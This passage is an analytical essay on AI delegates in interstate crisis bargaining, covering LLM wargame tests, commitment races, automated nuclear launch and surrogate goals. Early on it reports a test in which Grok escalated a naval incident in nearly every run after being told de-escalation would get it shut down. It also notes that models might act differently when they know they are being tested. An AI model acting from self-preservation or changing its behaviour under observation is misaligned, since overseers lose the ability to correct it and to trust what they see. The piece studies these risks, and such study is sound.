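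The scoring rewarded this behavior. Striking was the dominant strategy by design, and a strike ended the game, so no one could punish it later. Mistral may therefore have been following the scoring rather than showing a general tendency toward war. Still, the result suggests that a newer model won't necessarily refuse to act on such incentives.

Another test raises a problem for any AI that rival states might share. In the scenario, an enemy missile was about to kill 1,000 civilians, and destroying its launcher would kill 1,000 civilians on the enemy's side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck the launcher in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States against China, but never when the roles were reversed. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 didn't show this pattern. China would have good reason to reject a mediator that treated the two countries so differently, even if its published rule looked fair.

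An AI may also behave as if it has interests of its own. In a test involving a minor naval incident, all five models chose to de-escalate. Fitoussi then told them that parliament would permanently shut them down if they did so again. Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs, while the other four models almost always de-escalated. These tests need replication, but they show how an AI delegate could make a safe situation dangerous even when the states' own payoffs favour peace.

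### From a game to a government's decision

Telling a model to maximise points lets researchers compare its choices with theory, but it leaves out much of what a government would want to know. A state might instead tell its agent to avoid civilian deaths, protect an ally or obey a treaty, and the agent might then behave quite differently. The tests of cooperation mostly show that models can recognise when cooperation serves their instructions, and don't show that they would cooperate out of goodwill.

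Models may also recognise a test or a familiar story. Payne based his two superpowers on the early Cold War, and a model that noticed this might imitate what it had read instead of working out the best move. League and Dawson saw a clear case of such imitation in their Napoleonic wargames, where France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that knows it is in a test might be more careful because researchers are watching, or more reckless because nobody can get hurt.

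Playing a leader is also different from advising one, because a human leader can reject a bad recommendation. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But an adviser affects which options the leader considers, so a model that rarely recommends a nuclear strike but often suggests a nuclear threat could make such threats seem normal.

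In a simulation, a model may act as the referee and determine what each move achieves, so the outcome depends on its assumptions as well as on the players' choices. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform military planning or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. For now, Matlin would use open-ended wargames to look for failures in AI agents that might influence decisions.

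A more direct test would give experienced officials the same crisis with and without a model's advice, then compare their decisions. Jensen and colleagues call for such research on how people and models work together. The test would need enough groups of officials to separate the model's influence from ordinary disagreement among them, and it would have to use the system a government planned to use, with its own instructions, documents and tools.

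## Can the power to make binding commitments cause conflict?

A device that makes a state's promises believable can make its threats believable too. If a government could hand its missiles to an AI that nobody can overrule, it could credibly promise never to fire first, but it could also credibly threaten to fire unless a neighbour gave up a province. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, expects that if AI systems become much better than people at binding themselves, peace agreements would be more stable and threats would work better.

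### The advantage of committing first

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves loses. Two states in a dispute can face the same choice between yielding and holding firm. The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma with the two worst swapped, so each side does worst when neither yields.

| A state's own choice | Other yields | Other holds firm |
|---|---|---|
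| Yield | 2 | 1 |
| Hold firm | 3 | 0 |

Neither choice is dominant. A state should hold firm if its rival will yield and yield if its rival won't, so each wants to convince the other that it cannot yield. A driver could do this by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the car. If state A commits to holding firm and B sees this in time, B yields, so A gets 3 and B gets 1. But if both commit before seeing what the other has done, both get 0.

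*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the classic account of using a binding commitment to force a concession. A buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will lose $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price would cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The seller's best defence is to pay the third party to cancel the bet. An AI with fixed instructions might be a stronger commitment, because there would be nobody to pay off.

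Schelling also considered people who bargain by letter, where an offer binds its author as soon as it is signed. Two letters can cross in the post and leave both sides bound to incompatible positions. A party known to be unreachable has an advantage, since the other side's letter can't deter it.

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled seeing negotiators bind themselves during his five years of foreign-aid and military talks. Diplomats, for example, may stir up public opinion at home so that they can't make concessions. Such commitments are slow to arrange, and their strength is uncertain. Software could make commitments quicker to arrange and more rigid.

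### Commitment races

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) warned that AI systems might rush to bind themselves. An agent that chooses actions only by their consequences has an incentive to commit before its rivals do, possibly before it has worked out what it is committing to. Kokotajlo was especially worried about advanced AI that can modify itself.

Suppose A thinks the probability that B has already committed to holding firm is x, and that both will yield if neither commits. If A commits now, its expected payoff is 3(1 − x). If it waits, its expected payoff is 2(1 − x) + x, or 2 − x. Committing is better if x is below 50%. If a collision were worth −99 instead of 0, A should commit only if x is below about 1%.

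The prospect of a terrible outcome therefore makes a careful state slower to commit, but it also makes the threat more powerful. Suppose A announces that it has committed, and B suspects a bluff. B gets 1 if it yields, 3 if it resists a bluff and −99 if it resists a real commitment. B should yield if it believes there is more than about a 2% chance that the commitment is real.

B could discourage A from committing by sometimes refusing to yield. In the original game, if A knows that B yields to commitments only 60% of the time, A expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from committing, less than the 2 it gets if both yield. However, this policy is itself a threat that B has to make believable, and carrying it out hurts B too. It could also do serious harm if the two sides disagree about what is fair, because each would see the other's reasonable demand as bullying and punish it.

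Researchers haven't settled how serious the problem is. The essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that superintelligent systems could escape it, but in April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument.

Openness is only a partial remedy. The Effective Altruism Foundation notes that a country under close watch would find it harder to build a doomsday device secretly, which makes simultaneous commitments less likely. But openness also gives a state more reason to bind itself, because its rivals can see the commitment. The safest arrangement would let each side see the other's preparations early enough to object before any commitment became irreversible.

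Current AI systems may not be credible enough for such a race. Leskelä points out that large neural networks are hard to interpret, even for another AI, and that a system could change its surroundings before letting others inspect it. Leskelä also thinks early systems might be poor at making commitments and later ones much better. If only one side could make binding commitments at first, it could make final offers while its rival could only negotiate.

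### Automated nuclear threats

The closest historical case is the Soviet Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand. When switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to check for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and could not contact the country's leaders, it passed the authority to launch to an official in a protected bunker. Its purpose was defensive, to ensure that an enemy could not escape retaliation by killing the leadership first.

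A human therefore still had to decide whether to launch. A fully automatic system would launch without that decision, and a state could use one to protect a conquest. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether automation would make a nuclear threat more effective. Their participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO targets if the alliance used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

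| Participants | Effect of automation on the perceived chance of Russian nuclear use | Effect on willingness to cross Putin's line |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, 2023 | Up by 12 percentage points | Lower; strong opposition rose from 11% to 20% |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, 2024 | Higher | No significant effect |
| 117 British Members of Parliament, 2024 | None; about 39% in both versions | Support fell by about 9 percentage points |

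The second survey was a harder test because it left out a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The politicians read both versions in random order, while each member of the public read only one.

The politicians' answers matter most for policy, and they are puzzling because automation made the politicians less willing to fight but did not make them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain of their estimate with a machine involved, or may have thought an unprecedented threat would be easier to use as an excuse for backing down. The result is suggestive at best, because it comes from 117 participants and one scenario.

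The public also resisted more than the simple game of chicken predicts. In the first survey, 42% to 47% supported crossing Putin's line, depending on the version. People evidently put a high value on defending an ally, or thought Putin was bluffing.

A real government would have to prove that its system was switched on, a problem that the surveys removed. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note that a state would be unlikely to show its enemy the source code, and that it could avoid the risk of automating its weapons by falsely claiming to have done so. They think such a claim could still work if the target thought it reasonably likely to be true. They want a treaty against automated launch but concede that compliance might be impossible to check.

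### Extortion and mistakes

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". One of its examples is ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. The criminals must make a promise as well as a threat, since the victim won't pay unless it expects to get the data back. If the data are worth 100 and the ransom is 40, the victim should pay only if it thinks the chance of recovery is above 40%. An automatic system that guaranteed the return of the data on payment would make the crime more profitable.

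States could use similar tools for brinkmanship, deliberately raising the risk of disaster to make a rival back down. Hammond and colleagues warn that AI-controlled weapons could enforce complicated demands and that one commitment could trigger others across a network of agents. Credibility alone doesn't prevent this, as Payne's simulated nuclear crises also suggested.

An irreversible commitment also leaves no way to correct a mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and did not pass it on. An automatic system might have retaliated. If such a system had a 1% chance of launching by mistake each year, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over 20 years would be about 18%.

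People who can intervene don't always do so. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. According to Hammond and colleagues, the operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

### Commitments that respond to each other

An agent could avoid a collision by making its commitment depend on its rival's. Suppose A commits to holding firm unless B has already made an unconditional commitment to do the same. A will never collide with B, but B now has a good reason to commit unconditionally and get the payoff of 3. If A instead commits to yielding only to a rival that also yields, B gains nothing by holding firm. But if B has already committed to holding firm, both get 0.

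DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes the same difficulty with demands. Two AIs each lock in a demand for 60% of some resource, and each learns of the other's commitment too late. They could have promised to lower their demands if the two conflicted, but each may fear that its rival would exploit the promise by demanding more.

DiGiovanni works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems. The center's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes two phases. Before bargaining, each agent can restrict what it will later accept, choose whether to learn about the other's commitments, or spend more time preparing. The agents then exchange demands, and if these are incompatible, each does what it had planned to do if the talks failed.

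An agent might avoid learning about its rival's commitments so that the rival gains nothing by committing early. Schelling's unreachable letter writer has the same advantage, and the tactic is just as dangerous if both sides try it. The model doesn't assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, so it allows for two capable agents misjudging each other and fighting. That seems right for a new technology with no record of past bargains to learn from.

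### Making failure less costly

If some bargains are going to fail, the parties could make failure less destructive. One way is to give an AI a surrogate goal, something harmless to care about, so that threats will be aimed at that instead. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 and the name to a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann.

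Suppose B threatens to destroy A's port, worth 100 to A, unless A pays 10. A's AI negotiator pays 70% of the time. When it doesn't, B destroys the port, which costs B 5. Now suppose A designs the negotiator to respond to a threat to sink an empty barge exactly as it does to the threat to the port. B does better to threaten the barge, because the negotiator is just as likely to pay and sinking the barge costs B only 4.

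| B's target | A's expected loss | B's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Port | 37 | 5.5 |
| Barge | 7 | 5.8 |

Both sides benefit, though A still pays the same ransoms. The surrogate goal prevents destruction without preventing extortion.

This is a safe Pareto improvement, a term Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced. Such an improvement changes how the parties bargain and leaves all of them at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. They don't have to agree on a fair division, so it is easier to accept than an ordinary compromise.

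The weighted lottery discussed earlier can work in the same way. In that example, two states disputed a territory worth 100. War was worth 50 to A and 30 to B, while the lottery was worth 60 to A and 40 to B. The states could keep their original demands but commit to the lottery if talks fail. If their demands are compatible, nothing changes. If they aren't, each state expects to gain 10 compared with war. Binding commitments by AI systems could stop the loser of the lottery from backing out.

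### When would the parties agree to it?

The guarantee holds only if the parties don't change their demands in response. Suppose A would have asked for only 58 to avoid risking war, and B would have accepted the remaining 42. If failed talks lead to a lottery worth 60 to A, A has no reason to settle for 58. It asks for more, the talks fail, and B expects only 40, so B would have done better to refuse the lottery.

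DiGiovanni therefore proposes a condition called participation independence, which requires each side to make the same demands it would have made if the other had not joined the scheme. B would need evidence of what A would have demanded if B had not joined. This is far harder to check than what A actually demands, and human governments could hardly prove it. An AI might be able to, if others could inspect its decision procedure and run it on the case where B does not join.

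A state that stays out of the scheme might also bargain harder against those that join. And the parties might disagree over which improvement to use, for example if they prefer lotteries with different odds. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that agents would each choose to join if they commit independently of one another, can verify how each would have responded to other commitments, and don't expect to be punished for joining. But their method guarantees only that nobody ends up worse off than if they had fully given in to the other side's demands.

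DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use such methods by default, but that the systems or their developers might rule these methods out too early. A surrogate goal may work only if the AI adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. A sensible safety rule that forbids an AI to change its values without human approval could also prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when nobody is available to approve one.

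For rival states, surrogate goals look much less promising than lotteries. B will threaten the barge only if it believes that no one can overrule A's negotiator. If A's president can, B will threaten the port instead, because it knows that the president doesn't care about the barge.

### Should people be able to overrule the machine?

Governments have so far chosen to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites an American defence law for the 2025 fiscal year that calls for a human in the loop on nuclear decisions, and a late-2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on the same point. The agreement between Trump and Xi that Washington announced in November 2026 covers military decisions that use AI in general. Russia has made no such pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz.

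Human control limits automatic retaliation and gives someone like Petrov a chance to stop a mistake, but it may also let leaders break their promises. Hammond and colleagues observe that some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene, which gives states a reason to delegate more to machines.

Doubt about whether a leader will follow through weakens promises of restraint much more than nuclear deterrence. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a leader will not carry out the state's commitment. If an attack is worth 3 to the attacker when unpunished and −99 when met with nuclear retaliation, an attacker facing a 75% chance of retaliation expects about −74, compared with 2 for peace, so the threat still easily deters the attack. But in the earlier example of a state about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, its rival preferred to attack if it saw more than a 20% chance of being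 crushed later. A 25% chance that the leader will break the promise is therefore enough to cause that war.

This suggests giving machines the power to block an attack but not to order one. Agents that refuse to violate a treaty fit this rule, as do limits built into chips, but an automatic launch system doesn't. The rule would still allow some dangerous commitments, since an AI that can only refuse might refuse every compromise. A false reading could also make the AI block a state's defence during a real attack, so governments would probably want an override. Rivals would then have to judge how likely a government was to use it.
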